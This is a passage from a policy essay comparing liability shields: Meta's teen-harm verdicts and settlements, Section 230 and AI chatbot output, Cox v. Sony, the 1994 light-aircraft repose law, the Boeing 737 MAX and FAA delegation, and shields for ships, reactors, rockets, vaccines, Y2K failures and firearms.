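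New Mexico avoided part of that problem by suing over Meta's own statements and conduct. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) explains that the complaint deliberately did not treat Meta as a publisher. Jurors found 75,000 violations of a consumer protection law, each penalized at the maximum of $5,000, for a total of $375 million. In the second phase, Judge Bryan Biedscheid found that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance that contributed to a mental health crisis among teenagers and facilitated child sexual exploitation.

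Judge Biedscheid ordered time limits for minors, no overnight notifications, better age checks and other changes over five years, but he refused to ban infinite scroll and autoplay. *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that he thought a ban could unreasonably damage Meta's ability to compete and might violate the First Amendment and Section 230. The immunity therefore still limited the remedy in a case that Meta lost. The judge was concerned about Meta's ability to compete with platforms under no such order, and this concern did not depend on rivalry with a foreign country.

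Meta's settlement with 52 attorneys general, from states, territories and the District of Columbia, ended a federal trial after less than ten days. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta admitted no wrongdoing and agreed to nighttime limits for teenagers, an optional feed without personalized recommendations, and an outside auditor. About $5 billion of the money and stricter time limits both depend on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting equivalent terms. A separate agreement with Texas brought the potential total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

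These sums bear on the claim that liability favors large firms. Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) puts Meta's 2025 profit at about $60 billion, so the $942 million it owes in New Mexico equals less than six days of profit. Ortutay's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports annual revenue of $201 billion, and the guaranteed part of the national settlement is about 6% of that. A small platform might not survive a proportionate cost of litigation and could struggle to build the age checks. Bansal and Hendrix quote a former Meta employee who thinks the clause on rivals could give Meta leverage over its competitors. But the settlement's money is at least aimed at large companies, since the rivals it names are among the biggest in the industry.

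The objection about lawful speech concerns adults as well as children. Reason's *A Jury Hit Meta with a $375 Million Verdict* (2026) warns that age verification and limits on encrypted messages would make any account easier to link to a real person and expose users to identity thieves. Biedscheid avoided part of this danger by leaving a strict age-verification mandate to the legislature. But a platform still has to estimate everyone's age to treat teenagers differently.

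One verdict is also weak evidence about the other cases. Nothing suggests that 3,000 California suits are each worth the $6 million that K.G.M. won, which would total $18 billion. Gregory Dickinson of the University of Nebraska told Bansal that the companies have decent defenses on causation, because a plaintiff has to show that a specific feature harmed her. Settlements leave that question unanswered and create no precedent. The companies also settled the first federal test case brought by a school district. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, expected the next such trial in January 2027.

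In October a judge ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users about privacy and content moderation, according to Associated Press' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). It was the largest judgment of the year against the company. Section 230 offers little protection against a claim that a company lied about its own practices, because the claim concerns the company's own words.

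### Bills to end Section 230

Several members of Congress have proposed ending the immunity on a set date to force a replacement. In 2024 the Republican chair and the senior Democrat of the House Energy and Commerce Committee circulated a draft that would have ended Section 230 after December 31, 2025, but it never became law. In December 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham introduced a bill to repeal the section two years after enactment. The immunity remained in force during the 2026 trials, and any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

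Sponsors argue that platforms will negotiate seriously only when they stand to lose the protection. Opponents answer that if Congress failed to agree, services would again face the contradictory CompuServe and Prodigy rulings of 1991 and 1995. Full repeal would also remove protection from small forums and from users who share other people's posts, although the First Amendment would still block some suits. The sponsors have a reasonable point about bargaining, but the threat works only if Congress would let the deadline pass.

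### Copyright after *Cox v. Sony*

On the day the Los Angeles jury ruled against Meta and YouTube, the Supreme Court reduced online services' exposure to copyright claims. Sony and other music companies had sued Cox Communications, an internet provider, over customers who shared songs illegally. Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026) reports that the companies relied on more than 163,000 infringement notices. They argued that Cox kept repeat infringers online for their subscription fees while cutting off customers who did not pay. A jury had awarded the companies $1 billion, but an appeals court set aside the amount.

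The Court ruled for Cox. A provider is now liable for contributing to a customer's infringement only if it intended the infringement (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*, 2026). A plaintiff can prove intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Continuing to provide the connection while knowing about the infringement is not enough. All nine justices agreed on the result, but Justice Sotomayor wrote separately that other forms of secondary liability should remain available (AIPLA, *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision*, 2026).

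The *Cox* ruling made the Section 512 safe harbor less valuable by reducing the liability it protects providers from. Before the ruling, a provider that ignored notices lost its protection and risked large damages for helping known infringers, which gave it a reason to adopt and follow a policy of cutting them off. Now it can ignore the notices, lose the safe harbor and often still owe nothing. Mondaq's *The Supreme Court Resets Meaning of Contributory Liability in Copyright Cases* points out that the statute forbids courts to hold a provider's failure to qualify for the safe harbor against it.

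Following the rules still has some value. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* predicts that most services will keep doing so for an additional layer of protection. This is most plausible for sites that store users' files, because a copyright owner may accuse the site itself of copying or displaying a work. A company that only carries traffic has less reason to comply.

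Copyright owners can argue that the Court removed the incentive the 1998 bargain depended on, leaving them to pursue thousands of individual users. Internet providers can reasonably answer that ending a connection punishes everyone who shares it, and a single account may serve a family or a hospital. The safe harbor was also costly to rely on. The video site Veoh won a major case under Section 512 in 2009 and went bankrupt the next year, partly because of its legal costs. *Cox* may therefore help small services that could not afford to prove they had met every condition, though it also weakens the duties themselves.

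### Text that an AI model writes

Section 230 protects a service only from liability for information that "another" person or company provided. The statute defines a provider of information as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. Those words mainly determine whether a chatbot's answer counts as the developer's own information.

The case against immunity is that the model writes the text itself. If a user asks about a local politician and the model falsely states that the politician was convicted of bribery, no third party wrote the accusation. During oral argument in *Gonzalez* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI that generates poetry or polemics goes beyond selecting other people's content and would not be protected. Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230, have said that the law does not cover such output.

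Supporters of immunity argue that an AI model builds its answers from other people's text in response to a user's prompt. Courts have protected search engines that display extracts from websites. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit adopted a test under which a service loses immunity only if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. Supporters also argue that developers facing full liability might make their models refuse to discuss real people at all, and that small developers could least afford the lawsuits.

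Under the 2008 test, immunity depends on the output. A company whose chatbot accurately quotes a defamatory web page has a reasonable claim to immunity, because the chatbot is working like a search engine. A chatbot that reports an accusation as a conviction, or invents the whole story, adds the unlawful part itself. The hardest cases are faithful summaries of false sources, where the model generates the wording but someone else supplied the libel. *Anderson* would make immunity harder to get even there, since a court that treats choosing a video as the company's own speech would probably treat composing a paragraph the same way.

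Immunity may also differ among companies that handle the same AI answer. A start-up that displays text from another firm's model could argue that the model's developer is the other "information content provider." If courts agreed, the start-up could be immune while the developer remained liable. A website that hosts AI-generated text that a user posted has a more conventional defense, because the user provided the text.

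The best-known early rulings left these questions open. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, Walters, a Georgia radio host, sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused him of embezzlement. A state judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 under ordinary libel law. The journalist had not believed the claim, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and Walters had not shown that the company was at fault or that he had suffered damage.

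That same month a federal judge in Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed. A mother had sued the maker of a companion chatbot over her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company's motion to dismiss relied on the First Amendment and did not invoke Section 230. The judge declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and she allowed product liability claims over the app's design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

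## Aircraft safety after liability and oversight were reduced

Nobody can yet measure whether lawsuits make chatbots safer. Aviation is easier to study because the FAA registers every civil aircraft and investigators keep records of accidents. Two American cases also separate the effects of liability from those of government oversight, which usually act together. In 1994 Congress ended most lawsuits over old light aircraft but left the FAA's powers unchanged. Boeing remained liable for the 737 MAX, an airliner model that had one crash in 2018 and another in 2019, but the FAA had delegated much of its checking to Boeing employees.

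### The collapse of light aircraft production

American factories made about 18,000 general aviation aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994. General aviation is civil flying outside the airlines, much of it in small propeller planes. Manufacturers blamed the decline on lawsuits. Their liability costs rose from about $24 million in 1978 to $210 million in 1985. Cessna stopped making nearly all its propeller planes in 1986, and its chairman, Russell Meyer, promised to start again if Congress changed the law.

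Old aircraft were a large part of the manufacturers' liability problem. Helland and Tabarrok (2008) explain in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* that Cessna and Piper had been building planes since 1927 and Beech since 1932, and that people could sue them over any that were still flying. The average plane in the fleet was more than 24 years old.

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of August 1994, a statute of repose, ends the maker's liability 18 years after delivery for aircraft with fewer than 20 seats that were not flying scheduled passenger services. A replacement part starts its own 18-year period. People can still sue after that if the maker hid required safety information from the FAA or gave a written warranty, or if the victim was an emergency patient or was not aboard.

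Jobs were a prominent part of the case for the Act. Estimates of job losses ranged from 28,000 to 100,000, the machinists' union backed the bill, and the bill's main sponsors came from Kansas, where Cessna and Beech had their factories. Foreign competition was also raised, but often as an alternative to liability in explaining the slump, along with high interest rates, fuel prices, the end of a tax credit and a glut of used planes. A liability shield was the wrong remedy if foreign planes were simply better.

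The national race argument looks much less important here than the wish to save a failing industry. The Act protects foreign makers on the same terms as American ones, and nothing in it depends on what a rival does. Supporters did have grounds for a decent race argument, since a foreign newcomer had few old planes in America to be sued over, while Cessna had decades' worth.

Pilots' support for the Act was more unusual, because they were giving up the right to sue. *A Policy Investigation of Product Liability* (1993) reports that opponents had blocked reform since 1986, mainly out of concern that some victims would go uncompensated. Helland and Tabarrok think the Act passed only because pilots' associations lobbied hard for it. Pilots apparently cared more about having manufacturers to buy from than about being able to sue them.

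Cessna kept its promise, and a reorganized Piper returned to the market in 1995. Production rose substantially but stayed far below its late-1970s level, and prices kept climbing. So liability was probably an obstacle, but not the only one.

### Accidents before and after the Act

Helland and Tabarrok expected the Act to make old planes safer by reducing moral hazard. An owner who can sue the maker bears only part of the loss from a crash, and so has less reason to prevent one. If the maker pays a share *s* of a loss *L*, a precaution that lowers the yearly chance of a crash by *p* is worth *p*(1 − *s*)*L* a year to the owner. Suppose *L* is $1 million, *p* is 0.00084 and the maker would pay half. The precaution is worth $420 a year while the owner can sue and $840 once that right ends, so the owner would buy a $600 inspection only after losing the right to sue.

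This effect is normally hard to detect because the maker becomes less careful as the owner becomes more careful. Here, the plane had been designed and built at least 18 years earlier, so the maker's choices were mostly fixed.

The study used the FAA's registry and federal accident records for 1982 to 2003, which cover more than 210,000 aircraft. The economists drew a sample of 20,000 planes, half of which had been in an accident, and reweighted it to match the whole fleet. They left out helicopters. In their main comparison, they tested whether accidents among planes more than 18 years old fell after 1994 relative to accidents among younger planes, controlling for the model, the year it was built, the calendar year and the gradual effects of age.

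| Comparison | Change in the yearly chance of an accident |
| --- | --- |
| Planes over 18 against younger ones, before and after 1994 | Down 11.2% |
| Planes that reached 18 after the Act, before and after that birthday | Down 11.6% |
| 19-year-old planes against 17-year-old ones | Down about 15%, but not statistically significant |
| The main comparison with a pretend law in 1987 | No significant change |

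The main estimate is that risk fell by 0.084 percentage points from a base of 0.74% a year, or about 11%. The size of the fall depends somewhat on how the model treats a plane's age. It is 19% if risk changes linearly with age, and 10% to 12% with more flexible curves. The estimate in the version published in 2012 was 13.6%, as Tabarrok reported in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

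The main result comes largely from 1994, when manufacturers' liability ended for most of the fleet at once, so something else that happened that year might explain it. The second comparison is the most useful check on this because it covers planes that turned 18 years old in each later year. Their accident rate fell by about the same amount.

Some evidence also suggests that owners and pilots changed their behavior. In an FAA survey that covered only two years after the Act, the share of planes still in active use fell by about 5% once liability ended, and night flying, which is more dangerous, fell by about two-thirds.

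The economists had to rely on accident files to measure precautions, and careful pilots should appear in those files less often. To reduce this bias, they looked at accidents that investigators blamed on weather alone, which affect careful and careless pilots more evenly. In that group, recent inspections became 14.5% more common after the Act, and pilots were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans.

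### What the accident study can't settle

The study counts accidents per plane per year, not per hour flown. Some of the improvement may come from people flying old planes less, and Helland and Tabarrok think modest changes in the amount and type of flying were largely responsible. Flying less still prevents accidents, but it is different from flying more carefully, and owners lost some use of their planes. The study does not estimate what the extra precautions cost them.

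A more serious problem is that when the study splits accidents by severity, only minor ones fell. They were 12% of all accidents, so they would have had to almost disappear to produce an 11% fall in the total. The economists agree that such a large drop is implausible and put little weight on the result, because each category contains few cases. But the result does undercut their estimate that the Act would have prevented about 58 deaths a year, which assumes that fatal accidents fell along with the rest. Reporting could also have changed, since owners with nobody to sue have slightly less reason to document minor damage.

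The study's biggest gap is the Act's effect on manufacturers. It deliberately holds the plane's design constant, so it can't show whether the Act made new designs less safe. That effect may be modest, since manufacturers remain liable for 18 years and firms discount distant costs. At a 7% discount rate, a dollar of liability 18 years away is worth about 30 cents today. Manufacturers' weaker incentive to deal with defects in old planes is a bigger worry, though they remain liable if they hid information from the FAA, which covers the worst cases.

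Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, reach a similar conclusion about liability. They find that liability expenses rose 775% between 1976 and 1986, which cut sales of new planes by 90% and left pilots flying older ones. They also find that the aging of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% from 1981 to 2000, and that higher prices pushed some buyers toward homebuilt planes, which crash more often. If they are right, heavy liability can make people less safe by keeping safer products off the market. However, blaming lawsuits for the whole fall in sales seems too strong, because the industry had many other problems in those years.

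Together, the two studies are decent evidence that this shield did not make light aircraft more dangerous, and weaker evidence that it saved lives.

### How Airbus shaped the 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX in response to a foreign competitor. In December 2010 the European manufacturer Airbus launched the A320neo, promising that its engines would improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. Boeing had been planning a new small airliner. Then, in the spring of 2011, American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing planes for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds from Airbus. Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s, instead. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) cites an analyst's estimate that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion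 for a new aircraft.

The new engines were larger and sat higher and further forward, which made the nose more likely to pitch up. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down. MCAS acted on a single sensor, although the plane had two, so one faulty reading could send the plane into a dive.

Boeing wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training, and its senior managers tracked the schedule with a countdown clock in their conference room. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS, a piece of flight-control software, activated in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic." Federal guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Boeing had no legal duty to report the test result to the FAA, and it didn't. In June 2013, its staff agreed to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might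 mean "a greater certification and training impact."

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157 and bringing the deaths aboard the two flights to 346. In both cases, a bad sensor reading repeatedly triggered MCAS, software that pushed the plane's nose down. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after the second crash.

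Competition clearly put pressure on the design, but the pressure did not yet involve a national race argument. Boeing was worried about losing a customer and did not need Congress to relax a rule. An American competitor with the same engines would have had much the same effect.

### Boeing employees who worked for the FAA

The FAA has relied on manufacturers' employees to check designs for more than 50 years because it lacks the staff to check everything itself. A program created in 2005 let Boeing appoint and manage the employees who did these checks. By 2019, an FAA office of 45 people, including 24 engineers, oversaw about 1,500 of these Boeing employees.

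In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing, or 32%. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%, including the safety documents for MCAS, which it had at first kept for itself.

The worst lapse came in March 2016. Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power over the plane at low speed. Hours later, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.

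One Boeing representative asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single failed sensor, and another questioned in 2016 whether pilots could cope if it kept activating. The second concern never reached the FAA. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the representatives who responded said they felt "undue pressure." Boeing paid these representatives to check its own work, so each had a conflict of interest similar to that of the Atomic Energy Commission, which had to both promote and regulate the same industry.

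Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan," according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the figures on delegation and staffing come from the Transportation Department's inspector general and an international panel of regulators, so they don't depend on the committee's politics.

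The safety record is a better argument for delegation. American airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, when delegation was heavily used. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure responds that this record bred complacency. The international panel thought that FAA engineers would probably have caught the danger if they had known the details of MCAS. Boeing's silence about those details is therefore as much to blame as delegation, although delegation made it easier for Boeing to stay silent.

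### The Airbus argument reaches Congress

Boeing asked for more delegation while it was developing the MAX. Ray Conner, who ran its airliner business, told a 2015 House hearing that the FAA would struggle with three major redesigns at once and urged "accelerating the full use" of company representatives, Claims Journal (2019) reports. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Congress gave Boeing its power* (2019), supporters of delegation also said that a slow, understaffed FAA was holding back economic growth, an argument that, like Conner's, does not depend on there being a foreign rival.

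International Business Times' *Boeing 737 Max Crashes*, summarizing a *New York Times* investigation, reports that the lobbying campaign for the FAA's 2018 reauthorization law presented the agency's inefficiency as a threat to Boeing's ability to compete with Airbus. Boeing also helped write a report that congressional aides consulted while drafting the law. The campaign used a race argument to weaken oversight rather than liability. This account is secondhand. The oversight provisions were also part of a five-year bill covering everything from cell phones in flight to disaster recovery, so it is hard to infer from the votes how persuasive the argument was.

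The law largely removed the FAA's discretion over whether to delegate a task, according to AirInsight's *Congress has created a costly international patchwork quilt* (2019). A former FAA lawyer, quoted in Understanding Society's *Regulatory delegation at the FAA* (2019), said the law "mandated regulatory capture." This description is somewhat one-sided, since the law also required the FAA to set up an office to oversee delegation and an expert panel to review it.

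The 2018 law did not cause the crashes, because the FAA had certified the MAX in March 2017, about 19 months before the law took effect. But when Congress loosened oversight, about three weeks before the Lion Air crash, the existing checks had already missed a dangerous flaw.

### Oversight after the crashes

Congress reversed direction in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Before the crashes, it had mostly wanted faster, simpler certification, but afterwards it focused on safety, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. The act assigned FAA safety advisers to work with company representatives and authorized fines for supervisors who pressure those representatives. It also protected whistleblowers at manufacturers, according to Business Traveler USA's *Congress Passes FAA Management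 Reform*.

The reform kept delegation but limited it. The FAA now has to approve individual representatives, and it must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating the review of a critical system.

The FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft in 2019, and for its larger 787s in 2022. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, and the agency capped MAX production. It began easing its oversight in May 2025, when it renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years. That September it let the company resume issuing some airworthiness certificates, in alternating weeks with FAA inspectors.

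### Pilots, passengers and people on the ground

Boeing had no liability shield, yet the threat of enormous losses didn't make it more careful. The MAX crashes had cost it nearly $19 billion by January 2020, mostly because of the grounding. Moody's estimated that Boeing earned $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so the crashes cost it the profit on roughly 1,300 to 1,600 planes.

Boeing probably underestimated the risk badly. If managers put the chance of a $19 billion loss at one in 100,000, its expected cost was only $190,000. At one in 100, it would have been $190 million, and using both sensors would clearly have been worth the money. Liability gives a firm a reason to fix the dangers it takes seriously. Insurers were unlikely to spot a flaw that the regulator had missed. An independent regulator can find a danger before anyone dies, but the FAA had delegated much of that work to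 Boeing.

For light aircraft, other pressures to keep flying safe partly made up for the loss of lawsuits. The FAA still licensed pilots and required inspections. More importantly, the pilots who lost the right to sue were themselves at risk of dying in a crash, and they could reduce that risk by having the engine checked or not flying at night.

Passengers on a 737 MAX could not take such precautions, and even their pilots had not been told that MCAS existed. Their *p* in the formula for what a precaution is worth to the person at risk was close to zero. Removing their right to sue would have left them no safer and given Boeing less to lose. The same goes for people who live near a reactor or under a rocket's flight path, whose only real precaution is to move away. Helland and Tabarrok note that aviation is heavily regulated and that pilots have plenty of safety information, and say it is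 unclear whether consumers in other industries would respond the same way.

Under the 1994 Act, a pilot can't sue over a 30-year-old engine that fails, but someone in a house the plane hits still can, as can a patient who was aboard for emergency treatment. Ordinary passengers also lost their claims, although most of them know no more about the engine than the people in the house.

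## When shields are narrowed, and what brings it about

A shield is narrowed when a later statute or court ruling makes the shielded firm pay, or answer in court, for more than before. Congress narrowed the shield in the nuclear law after nine years, but it has left the 1994 limit on suits over old aircraft in place for 32 years.

Congress can narrow a shield by raising a liability cap, as it did for seagoing ships in 1935. It can add a duty, such as the 1966 requirement that reactor owners give up most of their legal defenses after a large radioactive release. It can make an exception for one kind of harm, as it did for sex trafficking in 2018, or for one class of firm, as it did in December 2022 when it took small passenger vessels out of the shipping cap (Maritime Law Association of Australia and New Zealand, 2024). A court can also reinterpret the statute, as the Ninth Circuit did in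 the Snapchat speed-filter case. Congress can also make firms pay into a compensation fund, or repeal the shield outright.

### Hard cases

Raising a liability cap only in line with prices does not narrow the shield, because the firm's real exposure stays the same. If the cap is fixed in dollars, inflation increases the firm's protection each year without any vote. In 2019 dollars, the $560 million nuclear cap was worth about $5 billion in 1957 and $1.48 billion in 1982, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's draft report to Congress (2021).

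Even a large increase can therefore leave firms better protected than before. In 1988 Congress set the most an owner could owe after another plant's accident at $63 million per reactor, and in 2005 it set a new maximum of $95.8 million. In 2019 dollars, the maximum fell from $136 million to $125 million. The sevenfold rise in the shipping minimum in 1984 also failed to keep up with inflation. The 1988 nuclear increase did narrow the shield, because the new overall cap of about $7.3 billion was roughly three times the original in real terms.

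The 1975 nuclear amendments also count as a narrowing. They left the cap at $560 million, so victims could recover no more than before, but they made reactor owners responsible for the government's share of the compensation.

The 1965 renewal also reduced the government's share, but it did not narrow the shield. Owners already had to buy all the insurance they could get, and the 1957 cap was $500 million plus that insurance. Congress froze the total at $560 million, so growth in insurance then reduced what the government would owe instead of increasing the amount available to victims.

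The payment also has to be for an injury. The 2025 duty to remove intimate images within 48 hours exposes platforms to federal enforcement but gives victims no new claim against them, so it adds a safety rule without narrowing Section 230.

Some amendments both narrow and widen a shield. The 1884 amendment excluded seamen's wages from the cap on shipowners' liability, which gCaptain's *Amendments to the Limitation of Liability Act Through the Years* treats as an important gain for crews. But Springer shows that the amendment also extended the cap to all of an owner's other debts and liabilities, so on balance it widened the shield.

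The hardest case is an 1871 steamboat safety law, which made owners fully liable to passengers hurt because someone broke its rules or because of a known defect in the steam equipment or hull. A federal court, in a ruling reproduced by OpenJurist, read this as a further condition on the cap, which would put the first narrowing well before the *Morro Castle* amendments of 1935 and 1936. But according to Justia's summary, the Supreme Court held in 1889 that the 1871 law did not supersede the cap, and an owner who knew of a defect had no right to the cap anyway. Springer calls the 1935 and 1936 amendments the first material change. 1935 is therefore the better date, though 1871 is a reasonable choice.

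Court rulings raise a similar problem because they often bind only one region. In 2008, the Ninth Circuit applied a test for Section 230 that let part of a housing discrimination case against a roommate-matching site proceed, ten years before Congress narrowed the law. The comparison below counts only changes that apply nationwide.

### Vaccines, Year 2000 failures and firearms

Rocket indemnity has the strongest race framing of the five main shields, and Congress has never narrowed it. This could mean that a race argument helps a shield last. Three laws that passed with little or no race framing can help test that idea.

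In the early 1980s, parents sued the makers of a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, alleging that it had caused brain damage. Two of the three domestic makers left the market, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. Injured families must first claim from a federal fund, but they do not have to prove fault. A tax on each dose pays for the fund. Families can reject the award and sue, but not over side effects that were unavoidable in a properly made vaccine with proper warnings.

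The Supreme Court read the vaccine liability shield broadly in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), holding that it bars every claim that a manufacturer should have designed a vaccine differently. Congress extended the shield to makers of vaccine ingredients in November 2002 and repealed the extension three months later, leaving the original protection intact. The vaccine injury compensation fund has paid out more than $5 billion, but it doesn't count as a narrowing because it was part of the original law.

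Businesses feared a flood of lawsuits if computers that stored years as two digits failed in 2000. The Y2K Act of July 1999 required plaintiffs to give notice and allow time for repairs, generally limited each defendant's liability to its own share of the fault, and capped punitive damages against small firms. It excluded personal injury claims and covered only failures before January 1, 2003. Few serious failures occurred and the flood of lawsuits never came, so industries had little reason to seek renewal, and the law expired without a dispute.

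After dozens of cities and counties sued gun makers and dealers, the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 barred most claims over a criminal's use of a gun. Supporters relied mainly on the right to bear arms and on the unfairness of blaming a seller for someone else's crime. The Defense Department backed the bill on grounds of military need, to protect a military supplier.

The firearms law still allows suits over defective guns and against companies that knowingly break laws on sales or marketing. After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, victims' families argued that the advertising for his rifle had violated Connecticut's unfair trade law. The state's supreme court let that claim proceed in 2019, and the rifle maker's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022. New York and several other states passed laws meant to fit the same exception. In 2025,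 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the law barred Mexico's suit against American gun companies. Victims can sue on more grounds in some states than they could in 2005, but Congress has not changed the shield.

### The shields compared

The delay in this table runs from enactment to the first nationwide narrowing, or to 2026 if there has been none.

| Shield | Race framing | First serious harm | First narrowing | Delay | Form | Trigger |
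| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ships, 1851 | Mild | *Portland* sinking, 1898, at the latest | 1935 | 84 years | Higher cap, plus liability for what the captain knew | *Morro Castle* fire |
| Nuclear power, 1957 | Weak and indirect | Three Mile Island, 1979 | 1966 | 9 years | New duty to waive defenses | Victims' difficulty in proving fault |
| Rockets, 1988 | Strong | None to the public | None | 38 years so far | | |
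| Light aircraft, 1994 | Weak | Crashes predate the law | None | 32 years so far | | |
| Section 230, 1996 | None | MySpace assault, by 2008 | 2018 | 22 years | Exception for one harm | Backpage ruling |
| Vaccines, 1986 | None | Injury claims predate the law | None | 40 years so far | | |
| Year 2000 failures, 1999 | None | None | None | Expired after 4 years | | |
| Firearms, 2005 | Little | Shootings predate the law | None nationwide | 21 years so far | | |

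The vaccine shield has lasted 40 years and the firearms shield 21, both without a race argument to support them, so a race argument isn't needed to explain why rocket indemnity has survived.

### Disasters

A visible disaster is the most natural explanation for narrowing a shield, and it fits the 1935 shipping amendments well. A few months after the *Morro Castle* disaster, the *Mohawk* sank, and its owners deposited $10,000 to cover all claims. The new rule would have required about $350,000. A 1935 trade report in the archive Maritime History of the Great Lakes traces the new law to investigations of both disasters. Springer adds that a court convicted the *Morro Castle*'s acting captain of criminal negligence, although the old law would not have treated his knowledge as the owners' knowledge.

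But deadlier wrecks had not led Congress to narrow the cap. Braden's *The Limitation Act in Admiralty Law* says the owners of the *Portland* sought the cap after it sank in 1898 with all 192 people aboard. Mondaq lists similar petitions for the *Titanic*, for the *Eastland*, which capsized in the Chicago River and killed at least 835, and for the *Princess Sophia*, which killed 364. With the *Morro Castle*, the *Deepwater Horizon* and the *Conception*, that makes seven disasters in which owners invoked the cap, and Congress narrowed it after two of them. These are famous cases, so Congress probably acted after a much smaller share of all fatal wrecks.

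The nuclear record fits this explanation less well, because the 1966 and 1975 changes came before Three Mile Island. The 1966 change dealt with the difficulty of proving fault, which was foreseeable without an accident. Claims from Three Mile Island stayed well within the plant's own insurance, which is the first layer of cover, and according to the Congressional Research Service, no American nuclear accident has exceeded that layer. The accident helped make the case for a higher cap in 1988, even though its claims were far below the old one.

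Rockets offer only limited support for the explanation that disasters lead Congress to narrow liability shields. They have harmed no one on the ground, and Congress has not narrowed their shield, so we can't tell from them what Congress would do after a bad accident.

### Expiry dates

Congress must vote to renew a shield that has an expiry date, so critics don't have to secure a vote themselves. Not counting stopgaps, Congress has renewed the nuclear law five times, in 1965, 1975, 1988, 2005 and 2024. The 1975 and 1988 renewals made owners pay more. Brown records that the authority lapsed between 1987 and 1988, so Congress was willing to let the date pass while it settled the terms. But the 1966 narrowing came a year after a renewal, when no deadline required a vote.

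Rocket indemnity has faced more deadlines but has never been narrowed. SpaceNews counted five extensions through 2009, and at least three have followed. The 2000 renewal came after a year's delay, according to FlightGlobal, but its terms were no stricter. In 2009 the House approved the renewal as a one-line bill, another SpaceNews article reports.

The industry defended the indemnity each time. In Satellite News' *Launch Indemnification Extended Another Five Years* (2004), a lobbyist for an aerospace trade association predicted that the launch industry would "probably wither" without some form of risk sharing. Eight years later, at a House subcommittee hearing that SpaceNews covered, Frank Slazer of the same association said that repeated extensions had created "the reasonable expectation that it will be renewed in the future." Critics get little leverage from a deadline when everyone expects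 Congress to extend it.

The two laws were renewed 13 times and narrowed twice, a rate of about 15% per renewal. That rate probably overstates the effect of expiry dates, since the 1975 and 1988 changes had other causes as well. Reactor owners had become able to pay, and organized opponents of nuclear power wanted better terms for victims. Rocket indemnity, by contrast, had cost the government nothing, and there was no injured public to organize.

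Congress can also give up this leverage by extending a shield for a long time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's draft recommended a ten-year extension so that lawmakers could reconsider the terms as old reactors closed and new designs arrived, but in 2024 Congress chose a 40-year extension.

### Firms that can afford to pay

The third explanation is that Congress narrows a shield once the industry has grown rich or insurers will cover it. This fits the 1975 nuclear law best. In 1957 there were too few reactors to share the cost of an accident, but by the mid-1970s there were dozens, with many more under construction. The government has also tried to set the charge at a level owners can afford. In 1976 Melicher, a University of Colorado professor, first studied what that level was, and the commission has updated the analysis several times. The 2020 version found that the owners it examined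 could afford $20 million to $50 million a year.

Money also helped narrow the shield in 2018. Large online platforms had opposed the sex-trafficking bill, but their trade group, the Internet Association, endorsed an amended version in November 2017. Those companies could afford moderators and lawyers that many smaller sites could not.

Yet rich industries have often kept their shields. In 2012 the government required between $23 million and $267 million of insurance per space launch, according to GAO, well below what insurers would cover. Congress renewed the indemnity in 2024, even though American companies led the world market by then. The government's share rises with inflation, but the $500 million ceiling on required insurance does not. If Congress had indexed the ceiling too, it would have been about $900 million by 2012. Shipowners have been able to insure nearly all their risks since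 at least the 1950s, and the law still caps their liability.

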